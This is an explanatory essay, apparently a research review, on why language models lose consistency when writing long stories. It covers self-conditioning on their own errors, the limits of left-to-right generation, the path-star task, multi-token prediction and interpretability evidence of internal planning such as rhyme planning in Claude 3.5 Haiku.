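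Other remedies worked less well. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking them to check their previous total first helped Gemma 3 at the beginning, but the checks filled the context window and accuracy later collapsed. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped, but only because a running total makes older turns unnecessary. This would not work for a novel, where later chapters can depend on details from much earlier ones.

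Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Without writing out their working, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six values at once. Among models that did write it out, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Newer models have since replaced all five models.

Working notes can contain errors. *FoE* (2026) reports that reasoning models often reuse a wrong value or assumption from earlier in their notes, and that many of their apparent corrections change the wording but keep the error. But *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that often still reach the right answer after someone inserts an error into their notes. In Jia and Mu's experiment with altered reasoning steps, the model openly corrected the error in 27% of cases and reached the right answer without mentioning it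 in another 45%.

### How far a running total resembles a story

Some parts of a story work like the running total. The model has to keep track of what day it is, how many keys there are and who knows about the marriage, and it can find these facts only in its own text. Most sentences don't require an exact value from the sentence before. For example, there are many good ways for the inspector to enter a room.

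Errors are also much sparser in long generated text than in Sinha and colleagues' histories, where up to 100% of the answers were wrong. At the higher rate that Wan and Chen found in newer models, about nine contradictions per 10,000 words, only about one sentence in 75 would contain a contradiction, assuming sentences average 15 words. Errors this sparse give a reader or a model little evidence that the author makes a mistake in every line.

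Direct evidence from prose suggests that self-conditioning has a weak effect. False opening facts in Zhao and colleagues' biographies barely lowered later accuracy. The steady rate of contradictions in ConStory-Bench also suggests a weak effect, because strong self-conditioning would make the later parts of a story worse. But some of the systems tested were reasoning models, which may not self-condition.

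### Tests from 2026

Several experiments from 2026 tested related effects with different tasks, but did not repeat the running-total task on the newest models. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), the model processed 400 records and numbered its answers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then secretly added 10 to one number in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each new message included a reminder of the true count, the model returned to the right number within two steps.

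This differs from self-conditioning because the model still added 1 correctly each time. It resembles the second spare key, which the model may treat as a fact in later chapters without making any new mistake. Irrelevant text also caused errors. When Serval inserted a block of it before every record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, although nobody had tampered with the history.

*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing cause and effect. It again used Qwen3-8B, this time in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The model succeeded in 40.1% of runs without failed actions, but in only 6.7% of runs where failures made up at least 40% of the history. This comparison exaggerates the harm caused by the failures, however, because harder tasks produce more of them.

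Wang and colleagues therefore paused runs partway through, inserted failed actions that changed nothing in the simulated house, and let the model continue. Three such failures lowered the success rate by 8.2 to 8.8 percentage points. Neutral text of the same length lowered it by 5.6 to 5.9 points, so about two thirds of the loss came from the extra text. Across all versions of the experiment, the content of the errors accounted for 1.9 to 3.8 points. For newer models, they report only correlations. GPT-5.1, for instance, succeeded in 80.5% of runs without errors and 33.3% of runs with them.

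In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each took over a half-finished planning task in which another model had already entered a wrong value. When a note identified the error and gave the correct value, the new model got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% after a note with no useful content. When the researchers instead rewrote the history so that the correct value seemed to be in place already, the score fell from 50% to 44%, because the wrong value was still in the plan.

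A story has no plan or house separate from its text, so correcting the sentence about the second key also corrects the fact. When a model writes in a single pass, the closest equivalent to the helpful note is a later passage that explains the extra key. However, Pakhomov and colleagues supplied the correction themselves, whereas a model writing alone would first have to notice the mistake.

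## Why the next word can depend on the ending

A model could avoid every slip and still write an opening that doesn't lead to a good ending. Early in the mystery about Edmund Vane, Ruth walks through the house at night and comes to the garden door. Whether she locks it affects which solutions are possible thirty chapters later, but a model writing in a single pass has to decide whether she does before it has written any of those chapters.

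Whether a next-token predictor *can* take the ending into account is a separate matter from whether ordinary training teaches it to.

### The case for writing from left to right

The strongest defence of autoregressive generation is the chain rule, which guarantees that for any distribution of texts, some next-token predictor can reproduce it. The chain rule doesn't guarantee that training will find that predictor. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a result that covers training. It considers tests that read a stretch of genuine text and the k tokens after it, then classify those k tokens as coming from the training texts or from the model. A test might check grammar, arithmetic or the number of spare keys. The paper shows that minimizing the next-token loss, for a network of suitable size, gives a model whose k tokens no such test of limited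 size can distinguish from those of the training texts by more than a small margin ε.

The proof turns a successful test into a way to improve the model, by lowering the probability of the continuations that the test flags. If a slightly larger network can't reduce the loss by at least ε²/4k per token, no such test exists. With ε at 0.1 and k at 100, that threshold is 0.000025, so a fault that spans 100 tokens may make only a tiny difference to a model's log loss.

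The theorem applies to recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in order and keeps a running memory, and it assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss. For a novel, the bigger limitation is the window length, k. The missing key may go unexplained for 70,000 words, so k would have to be around 90,000. The bound on network size grows roughly with the cube of k, which might be tolerable, but the bound on running time grows faster than exponentially. Real models may do far better than these bounds, but the theorem offers no practical guarantee at that length.

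### Writing toward a required ending

Suppose the book has to end with the discovery that Tom slipped in by the garden door, which Ruth had left open for him. Call this ending C. The text so far doesn't mention it. To write toward it, the model needs the probability of each next token given both the past and C, which Bayes' rule supplies:

$$P(x_t \mid \text{past}, C) = \frac{P(x_t \mid \text{past}) \; P(C \mid \text{past}, x_t)}{P(C \mid \text{past})}$$

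The first factor in the numerator comes from an ordinary language model. The second is the chance that the book reaches the required ending if it continues with x_t. The denominator is the same for every candidate and only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Housekeepers usually lock doors at night, so suppose the model gives "locks the door" a probability of 0.9 and "leaves it open" 0.1. Suppose also that the ending works in 60% of continuations if Ruth leaves the door open, but in only 5% if she locks it, because the story then needs something like a later scene in which she creeps back down to unlock it.

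| Continuation | Probability from the past | Chance that the ending works | Product | Probability given the ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "locks the door" | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.43 |
| "leaves it open" | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.060 | 0.57 |

The less likely action is now the better choice. A model that doesn't account for the second factor will have Ruth lock the door nine times out of ten, and a reader of chapter one would see nothing wrong with her locking it.

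Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, show that an ideal next-token predictor has this second factor built in. They compare next-token models with energy-based models, which give one score to a complete text and so can judge its ending directly. The two kinds correspond exactly. Any scoring of whole texts has a matching next-token model, whose score for a token is

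$$q(\text{past}, x_t) = r(\text{past}, x_t) + V(\text{past}, x_t)$$

where r is the immediate score of the token and V is the value of everything that could follow it. In the example, r is the logarithm of the ordinary probability and V is the logarithm of the chance that the ending works. "Locks the door" scores −0.11 − 3.00 = −3.11, and "leaves it open" scores −2.30 − 0.51 = −2.81.

So a next-token model can plan, in the sense that its scores for the next token can reflect what could come later. But V at each position depends on V at the next, and so on to the end of the text. Calculating it exactly requires working backward from every possible ending.

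### The cost of summing over continuations

The chance that the ending works is a sum over every way the book could continue, weighted by the probability of each continuation. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) illustrates the problem with a much simpler example, the probability that a text of fixed length ends in the word "love". Even this requires a sum over all the texts that end that way. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible continuations of 20 tokens.

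Sampling avoids the full sum. In the example, the ending works in 10.5% of all books, so someone could have the model write complete books until one has this ending. This takes between nine and ten attempts on average, and it selects each possible book with exactly the right probability. But the number of attempts grows quickly as more things have to work out. If the key, the alibi and the marriage each had an independent 10% chance of working out, it would take 1,000 books on average to get one where all three do.

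An option that takes less computation is to give the model a few sampled continuations as input before it picks each token. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) reports that models built this way outperformed ordinary models with more parameters on several tasks. It also reports that on some tasks the benefit may have come from the extra computation rather than the information in the continuations.

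Several theorems show that no clever shortcut can work in every case. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, consider texts that consist of a logic puzzle followed by a solution. One of their puzzles is

$$(A_1 \lor \lnot A_2 \lor A_3) \land (A_1 \lor \lnot A_4)$$

in which each A is true or false, ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The solution 1101 makes A₁, A₂ and A₄ true and A₃ false. Checking it takes a moment. But to predict its first digit, a model has to know whether any solution starts with 1, and for long puzzles nobody knows a method that is always fast.

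Lin and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no autoregressive model can get such texts right at every length if its parameter count and computing time grow only polynomially with length, for example with its square or cube. Any such model must either give some correct solutions zero probability or give some wrong ones a positive probability. This holds however much training data is used, and even if next-token probabilities are allowed to be off by some constant factor. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves a similar result for filtering a model's outputs with a test. For some efficient model and efficient test, no efficient autoregressive model can produce exactly the outputs that pass.

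Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, show that the difficulty arises even when only the text's length is fixed. In their construction, a model writes one random digit for each variable of a logic puzzle. If the digits solve the puzzle, it stops. Otherwise, it writes one more token before stopping. Every step is easy to compute. For the four-variable puzzle above, 11 of the 16 possible combinations of digits solve it, so the chance of getting the shorter text is 11/16. Calculating that chance for any such model is the same as counting a puzzle's solutions, which is #P-hard and thought to be at least as difficult as finding one.

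Language models have trouble writing toward a required ending. When asked for a line of exactly twelve syllables whose last word rhymes with "time", they often miss by a syllable or end on a near rhyme. Conditioning on a beginning is easier, because the software just puts that text in the context window and the model continues from it.

These results are worst cases, so they don't show that any actual novel is too hard to write from left to right. A detective story has a handful of suspects, not hundreds of logical variables, and a writer needs a good ending more than an exact probability. But the theorems do show that a next-token probability can exist and still be impractical to compute, so the chain rule alone doesn't guarantee that writing from left to right is practical.

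### Why a plan has to come first

Cao and Vempala give an example in which the order of work determines how hard a sentence is to produce. To complete "The prime factors of 49990139543 are", a model has to factor the number, and for large enough numbers no practical method is known. A program that only has to produce *some* correct sentence of this form can avoid factoring by picking the primes first, multiplying them and then writing the sentence.

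In *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) generalize this to any function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Texts that give the function's output before its input are hard to generate from left to right. A system that can insert text anywhere can generate them easily by writing the input first and then putting the output in front of it. They prove that insertion can efficiently produce some texts that no fixed order of writing can, whether forward, backward or shuffled.

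A mystery writer has a similar advantage. It is easier to decide that Ruth left the door open for her husband and then invent clues than to invent clues and find a solution that explains them all. A model can get much of the same benefit from writing a plan z before the text x:

$$P(z, x) = P(z) \times P(x \mid z)$$

The plan is now in the model's context window. If it contains the line "Ruth leaves the garden door open for Tom", the model can find and follow that line when it reaches the door, and no longer has to account for every possible version of the book.

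However, the plan must come before the text. Lin and colleagues prove that hidden notes written before a text greatly expand the range of texts an autoregressive model can produce. Notes written afterward don't expand it, because the text can't depend on notes that didn't exist when it was written.

Arnon and colleagues also show that a generator with no private memory can approximate one that has k bits of it, in which it could keep the culprit's name, but needs about 2^k times the computational resources. Storing one culprit out of eight takes 3 bits, so the factor is 8. Storing twenty independent yes-or-no decisions about the plot takes 20 bits, so the factor is about a million. This is an upper bound, though they argue that one natural way of doing without the memory can't avoid the factor in the worst case. A model without private memory may therefore need few extra resources to stay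 consistent with a single secret, but may need far more to follow a detailed plan it hasn't written down.

A plan doesn't remove every difficulty. If a user supplies the number to be factored, the model can't choose the primes first. A novelist faces a similar problem when a publisher sends ten finished chapters by someone else and asks for an ending that explains everything in them. Notes can give both of them room to search for a solution, but they still have to do the search.

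### A task with one decision

Even where lookahead is easy to compute, training may fail to teach it. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the path-star task to show this. The task uses a star-shaped graph, which has a central node with D arms, each a chain of nodes. The model receives all the links in random order, along with the central node and the node at the end of one arm, and has to write out the path between those two nodes.

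In a small example with two arms, the links are 59→2, 46→55, 29→12, 23→52, 6→59, 29→46, 55→23 and 12→6. The task is to get from 29 to 2. The answer is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2.

The only choice is at the first step, from 29 to either 12 or 46. After that, each node has one outgoing link. Working backward from 2 makes the first step easy too, because only 59 leads to 2, only 6 leads to 59, and only 12 leads to 6.

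Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba networks on 200,000 graphs of a single shape until the networks predicted every training answer correctly. On new graphs of the same shape, the networks did about as well as guessing an arm at random. They were right about 50% of the time with two arms and about 20% with five.

Bachmann and Nagarajan blame teacher forcing, which gives the network the true answer so far as input during training. When the network learns to predict 6, it already has 29 and 12, so it can look up the link that starts at 12. It can predict 59 and 2 the same way. The researchers call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language.

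The shortcut lets the network predict every token except the one for the first step, so it has to learn the whole backward search from that one token. This is hard because a partly correct search does not improve the prediction. If each of four steps could use any of ten candidate operations, there would be 10,000 combinations, and a network that got three of the steps right would still predict the token no better than chance.

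To confirm that the networks had learned the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan placed a randomly chosen first step in the answer. The networks almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the target. When they trained the networks to write the path in reverse, which requires no lookahead, accuracy rose sharply. They also removed the shortcut by replacing the true earlier nodes with blank tokens during training. The networks then learned the task on some of the easier graphs, but on most they couldn't fit even the training examples.

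This failure differs from compounding error because the mistake comes at the first decision, when there are no earlier mistakes to build on. A program that checks and backtracks can't rely on good next-token predictions here, because the network never learned to make them. The failure is consistent with Cao and Vempala's theorem, since a network with the lowest possible loss would solve the task, but ordinary training doesn't produce one.

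### How fragile the failure is

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that the path-star task says little about next-token prediction in general. The original task did defeat Frydenlund's small transformers too, even on graphs with only nine nodes. But several minor changes made it learnable, most of them with ordinary teacher forcing:

- hiding or replacing some of the earlier nodes of the answer during training;
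- naming a random node on the arm as the target, instead of always the last one;
- mixing arms of different lengths;
- training on certain branching trees and testing on the original stars.

Some of these changes leave the shortcut available, so the shortcut can't be the whole explanation. According to Frydenlund, they all break the task into smaller versions of itself. A network that sometimes has to find a target two links away can learn one backward step, then extend it to targets three and four links away. In the original task, every example requires the full search.

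Frydenlund also tested whether choosing the arm was the hard part. In one experiment, the network first wrote notes that paired the first node of each arm with its last. It learned to list the right nodes but not to match them, and solved the task in only 4 of 80 runs. It couldn't trace the links from one end of the correct arm to the other, even when one end was identified. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing the arm, not planning. Whether this conclusion holds depends on what counts as planning, since a large part of plotting a mystery is working backward from the outcome through the events that led to it.

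Frydenlund tested the fixes on graphs with two to five arms and paths of 5 to 15 nodes, and every fix stopped working as the graphs grew. Success also depended on the setup. Naming a random node as the target worked well in Frydenlund's version of the experiment, but in only 3 of 20 runs under conditions close to the original ones. The reply shows that next-token training can teach this kind of lookahead, but not that it does so reliably or on a large scale.

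### From graphs to stories

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that training on novels causes the same problem when an early conflict depends on a backstory revealed later. When the model learns to predict the resolution, its input already contains the backstory, so it can learn to write a plausible resolution by simple deduction. It then gets little practice at choosing a backstory before writing the conflict. They expect such a model to introduce conflicts and backstories "on a whim" and then force contrived resolutions on them.

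Frydenlund calls this conjecture unfounded, or at least extremely limited. If varied lengths and subtasks are enough to make lookahead learnable, ordinary text should offer plenty of both. A joke sets up its ending a sentence ahead, an anecdote a paragraph ahead, and a short story several pages ahead. But neither side trained a model on stories to test this, so the conjecture remains open.

The comparison is also weak for open-ended prompts. The path-star prompt includes the target, so exactly one first step is correct. A request for a detective story usually doesn't specify the culprit. It is like asking for a path from the center to the end of *any* arm, which a model can do perfectly by choosing an arm at random and following the links. Lookahead matters more when the user specifies the ending, or when some openings leave far fewer good endings than others. Otherwise, the model mainly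 has to stay consistent with what it has already written.

### Predicting several tokens at once

In multi-token prediction, the network has to predict the next k tokens at each position, not just one. It has a separate output for each distance, and the loss at position t is the average over all of them:

$$\text{loss}_t = -\frac{\log p_1(x_{t+1} \mid \text{past}) + \cdots + \log p_k(x_{t+k} \mid \text{past})}{k}$$

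Here the past runs up to and including token x_t, and p_m is the output for the token m places ahead. With k = 1, this is ordinary next-token training. For larger k, the shortcut in the path-star task stops working for most outputs, because the network has to predict node 59 without seeing node 6.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained networks this way on stars with two arms. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data they used. Training the networks to predict one extra token raised it to 100% with 500,000 examples. In the test, the networks still wrote one token at a time using only their next-token output, so the improvement came entirely from training, and writing from left to right was not the obstacle.

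Training a model to predict a single extra token can help because it lets the layers learn in sequence. In the smallest version of the task, each path has a start, a middle and an end. The token two places ahead is the end node, which is already in the prompt, so predicting it gives the first layer of the network a simple training signal to attend to that node. The second layer can then find the node that links to it, which is the middle node and the correct first step. Under ordinary training, the two layers have to learn their parts together, and neither is useful without the other.

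Huang and colleagues then tried a tree that branches at every node, so the previous node alone never determines the next. Networks trained the ordinary way did learn this task as data and network size increased, which supports Frydenlund's view that the star is an unusual case. Multi-token training still worked better in most settings.

It also helped with two kinds of puzzle, Countdown and 3-SAT, but by very different amounts. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. 3-SAT is a logic puzzle like the one from Lin and colleagues.

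| Tokens predicted in training | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 60.3% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 28.2% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 69.5% |
| 5 | 62.8% | 82.8% |
| 7 | 64.9% | 87.5% |

For ordinary language the gains are much smaller. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) reports that models with 7 billion parameters did no better on standard multiple-choice tests when trained to predict two tokens, and did slightly worse when trained to predict four. Summaries improved a little. On a collection of news articles, four-token training raised a score for overlap with human summaries from 16.88 to 17.58.

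Developers have since adopted the method at scale. *AdaMTP* (2026) credits it with more efficient use of data and better long-range planning, but the range is short. According to *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 looks ahead by a window of three tokens, at most a few words, and does so mainly to speed up generation. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) points out that such training still rewards accuracy within a step or a short block.

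Raising k to 90,000 wouldn't solve this. The exact word at a given spot in the last chapter is almost impossible to predict from chapter one, so a network would learn little more than which words are common. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens* gives the network the easier task of ranking upcoming tokens by how soon they appear. Frydenlund used a similar ranking on the path-star task, where it worked better than the other two ways of predicting the future that he tried. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues instead train a model to look ahead in its internal values, so that it doesn't have to commit to a single token at every step.

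*Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) reports that ordinary models hold some information about later tokens even without these changes. How much they hold and how far ahead it extends need to be measured separately.

### Putting the future into the training text

The distance problem is easier to solve by changing the training text than by changing the network. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) copy text from later in a document and insert it at an earlier point, between two special markers. They train the network on a mixture of altered and unaltered documents, with the usual next-token loss. The network learns that a passage between the markers describes what comes later, and that the text after the markers should lead there.

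The trained model can generate text normally, without the markers. Or the software can insert the opening marker, and the user or the model fills in the goal. Thankaraj and colleagues compared these options on the path-star task.

| Training and writing method | 2 arms, length 5 | 5 arms, length 5 | 20 arms, length 5 | 2 arms, length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50% | 20% | 5% | 50% |
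| Inserted goals, normal writing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Inserted goals, model writes a goal first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91% |

*The inserted goals are random stretches of the correct path, excluding the first step.*

After training on the altered text, the model chose correctly on short paths without writing down a goal. On longer paths, it still guessed unless it wrote a goal first, which meant it was no longer working in a single pass. This suggests that the model, at least at this size, could hold a short plan internally but needed to write out a longer one.

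The method also helped networks reproduce the steps of an algorithm that finds connected groups in a graph. On the largest graphs, accuracy rose from 27% to 48% with normal writing. Thankaraj and colleagues also report improvements for stories, where they phrase the goals in ordinary language as "I want the [k]th sentence from here to be" followed by a sentence. In principle, a goal set at the garden door could specify a sentence in the last chapter, but a sentence a few lines ahead is a much easier target than the solution of a novel.

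Other methods evaluate the model's own output as a whole. Reinforcement learning, for example, can reward a finished text. Blondel and colleagues show that the ideal result of this training is an energy-based model, which scores complete texts, and that the training amounts to fitting next-token scores to that model's scores. In principle, this could teach a model to leave the garden door open, because books in which Ruth locks it would earn lower rewards on average. In *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) train a model without a reward, by matching the general features of its outputs to those of the reference texts. They report the same accuracy as reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

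For a novel, the reward has to come from a judge that can tell, for example, whether the story ever explains why a key disappeared. A single verdict at the end of 100,000 tokens also gives little information about which tokens caused a failure.

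## How far ahead models plan without a written plan

Predicting one token at a time doesn't rule out a language model having a plan, just as a person who speaks one word at a time may already know how the sentence will end. To predict a token, the network computes thousands of numbers, called activations, at each layer for every token in the context window. When it predicts later tokens, it can use the activations of earlier ones through attention. Activations at the start of a line could therefore hold information about the line's last word, although nothing in the text reveals it.

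A model plans internally when its activations at one point represent something it will write later and influence the words leading up to it. In the mystery about Edmund Vane, the model might write that Ruth leaves the garden door open because its activations already represent Tom coming in through it. It might also write this by chance, and the sentence would look the same, so researchers have to examine the network itself to tell the two cases apart.

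### Decoding, intervention and alternatives

One kind of evidence comes from probes, which are small programs trained to predict later text from a model's activations. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that text. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that this isn't enough to show planning. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output far ahead, but counting in twos takes no planning. A probe can also find information that the model never uses.

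Researchers can get stronger evidence by intervention, changing the activations and checking whether the later text changes, but even this may not show planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the activations at "Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that information may stop the model from writing "Austin", but the model would write "is" either way. Hanna and Ameisen therefore require that an internal representation both cause the later word (forward planning) and shape the words before it so that they lead to it (backward planning).

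Hanna and Ameisen tested small cases of planning with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" before it can write "accountant". The smallest models in the Qwen3 family always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter version correctly wrote "an" more than 80% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the activations that represent "accountant", the models that had written "an" became less likely to write it.

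A third kind of evidence for planning is activations that represent more than one possible continuation, much as a writer with a plan may compare several endings before choosing one. The evidence is stronger if the model switches to another continuation when researchers suppress its first choice.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence comes from an Anthropic study of rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model the company released in October 2024 (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

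Lindsey and colleagues found that the model represented possible rhymes before it wrote any of the second line. They had expected it to improvise, writing sensible words and choosing a rhyme only at the end. To check, they trained a more readable stand-in for parts of the network. It breaks the activations down into 30 million features, many of which respond to a single concept, such as a word or a sound. At the line break, features for the sound of "grab it" had already activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit".

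When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote that the hunger was "a powerful habit". The earlier words in the line changed along with the last one because the original uses "like" to set up a comparison with a rabbit, and the "rabbit" features had helped produce "like". In another test, they suppressed the features for both "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green". This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break.

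They then added "rabbit" or "green" to 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The count may include some near misses, since one listed success for "rabbit" ends with "a timid hare".

For the carrot couplet, the study has evidence of all three kinds, including a second candidate word that the model used once the first was removed. That plan covered only one line of seven words. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may have improvised the others, or the method may have missed the plan. They say their tools gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

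### Rhymes in other models

Smaller models can write a rhyme without this kind of plan. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. It produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

Nainani and colleagues count a feature as planning only if it meets two criteria. First, it must promote a particular later token. Second, suppressing it early must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the text. No feature in the couplet met both criteria. The features for "habit" mattered only when the model was about to write the word, so it seems to have improvised a good rhyme.

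In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in activations between lines that end in one rhyme sound and lines that end in another, then added it at a single token near the end of a new first line. In one example, Gemma 2 9B originally followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the change, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

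Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words of the second line set up the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. The researchers conclude that even models with one billion parameters plan, though more weakly than larger ones.

Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar experiment on Qwen3 models and found little backward planning. In the larger models, changing the activations produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before it led to the new rhyme no better than the original words did. They found that when the model detects that the second line is about to end, it retrieves the sound to match from the end of the first line, which needs very little planning.

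Part of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as a plan. The sound to rhyme with is already in the first line, so a model can look it up at any time. The word "rabbit" isn't in the text until the model writes it, so representing that word in advance is a stronger sign of planning.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested where models with up to 70 billion parameters store the rhyme. They ran a model on two versions of a first line, one ending in "fright" and the other in "fear", and copied activations from the second run into the first, either at the last word or at the line break.

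| Model | New rhyme after a change at the last word | New rhyme after a change at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could decode the coming rhyme, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information there. The others continued to rely on the earlier rhyme word. Size alone can't explain the difference, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B. The result also supports Hanna and Ameisen's warning that activations can contain information about later text that the model doesn't use.

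Ma and Rui also tried to decode later words in ordinary text from a general collection. For words eight tokens ahead, their probes did no better than guessing common words. The probes could often decode the rhyme word, even though it was also about eight tokens ahead on average. Models therefore seem to hold more information about a later word when the form of the text makes that word important.

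### Planning in computer code

Nainani and colleagues also applied their criteria to 60 short programming tasks that Gemma-2-2B could solve. They found planning in 13 tasks and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the other 36. The share of tasks that involved planning could therefore be anywhere from 22% to 82%, depending on how many of the unclassified ones did.

In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. Python counts from zero, so the number 1 selects the second item. Before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule, a feature was already promoting the "1" that came eight tokens later. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests.

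Many of the other cases were ambiguous. In some, the later token already appeared in the prompt, so the feature might have represented the prompt rather than a plan. In others, suppressing a feature removed the later token by making the model write nonsense, as almost any serious damage to the network would.

A plan can also be wrong. When an earlier version of the model, without instruction tuning, had to write a mathematical formula, its activations promoted both the correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign. It used the minus sign and got the formula wrong, but wrote the correct formula when Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus sign option. The untuned version solved all 11 tasks in which the tuned model improvised, but only 7 of the 13 in which the tuned model planned.

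Nainani and colleagues selected only tasks that the tuned model had solved, so the comparison favors it. Still, the untuned version failed only on tasks where the tuned model planned. Nainani and colleagues conclude that tuning improves a model's choice among plans but doesn't create the ability to plan.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing does little to train models to plan ahead, much as Bachmann and Nagarajan argued about the path-star task. A model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant". Reinforcement learning may encourage planning more, because the model has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes.

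### What a paragraph break contains

A writer may know what the next paragraph is about before choosing its words. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of information in Llama 3.2 3B. They recorded the model's activations at the break between two paragraphs and tried to reconstruct the next paragraph from them.

In one method, they put the activations into a copy of the model that had no other text and let it generate text. In the other, they trained a simple decoder to convert the activations into a summary vector, a list of numbers that represents a paragraph's meaning, and turned that vector back into text. For comparison, they also gave the copy from the first method the first few tokens of the real paragraph.

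| Information available | Similarity to the real next paragraph |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Activations, placed in an empty copy | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| Activations, with the trained decoder | 0.55 |
| All the earlier text | 0.82 |

*Average similarity in meaning, where 1 is the highest possible score.*

On this measure, the activations were about as informative as the paragraph's first five tokens. In other comparisons, the figure was closer to ten. The opening words of a paragraph often reveal its subject, and the activations contained similar information, so this doesn't mean that the model knew the exact next five tokens and nothing after them. The trained decoder produced text in the same or a related field 76% of the time, but matched the details reasonably well only 3% of the time. The figures for the empty copy were 43% and 15%.

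Pochinkov and colleagues then tried to decode an outline of the whole text from the activations just before the model started writing. The decoded outline matched the subject of the real one at least moderately in 54% of cases, but shared even minimal details with it in only 24%. The match in subject is weak evidence of a plan, because the user's request had already described the topics to cover, and the activations could simply reflect what the model had just read.

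A further test, on the larger model Gemma-2-9B, suggests that the model plans the next paragraph only when it gets there. Pochinkov and colleagues had it write two paragraphs on different topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture. They decoded the activations at each token near the paragraph break and compared the results with the second paragraph. The average similarity was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it.

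This kind of planning would keep a paragraph on topic, but to plant a clue about the spare key, a model would need information about a scene many paragraphs away. Pochinkov and colleagues also leave open how much the information they decoded affects what the model writes.

### Horizons that depend on the task

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how quickly information about later text fades with distance. They trained small models on artificial tasks and compressed the activations into a limited set of codes. Let A be the code for the activations from everything the model has read before it starts writing, and let B be the code for the activations that determine a particular later token. The mutual information between them is

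$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

It is zero if knowing A doesn't help predict B, and it rises as A becomes more useful. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare these values only within a task, because compression discards some information.

In one task, the models completed sentences from an artificial grammar. The mutual information between what they had computed before writing and the token ten positions ahead was only about a fifth of that for the first token, so most of the computation concerned the next few tokens.

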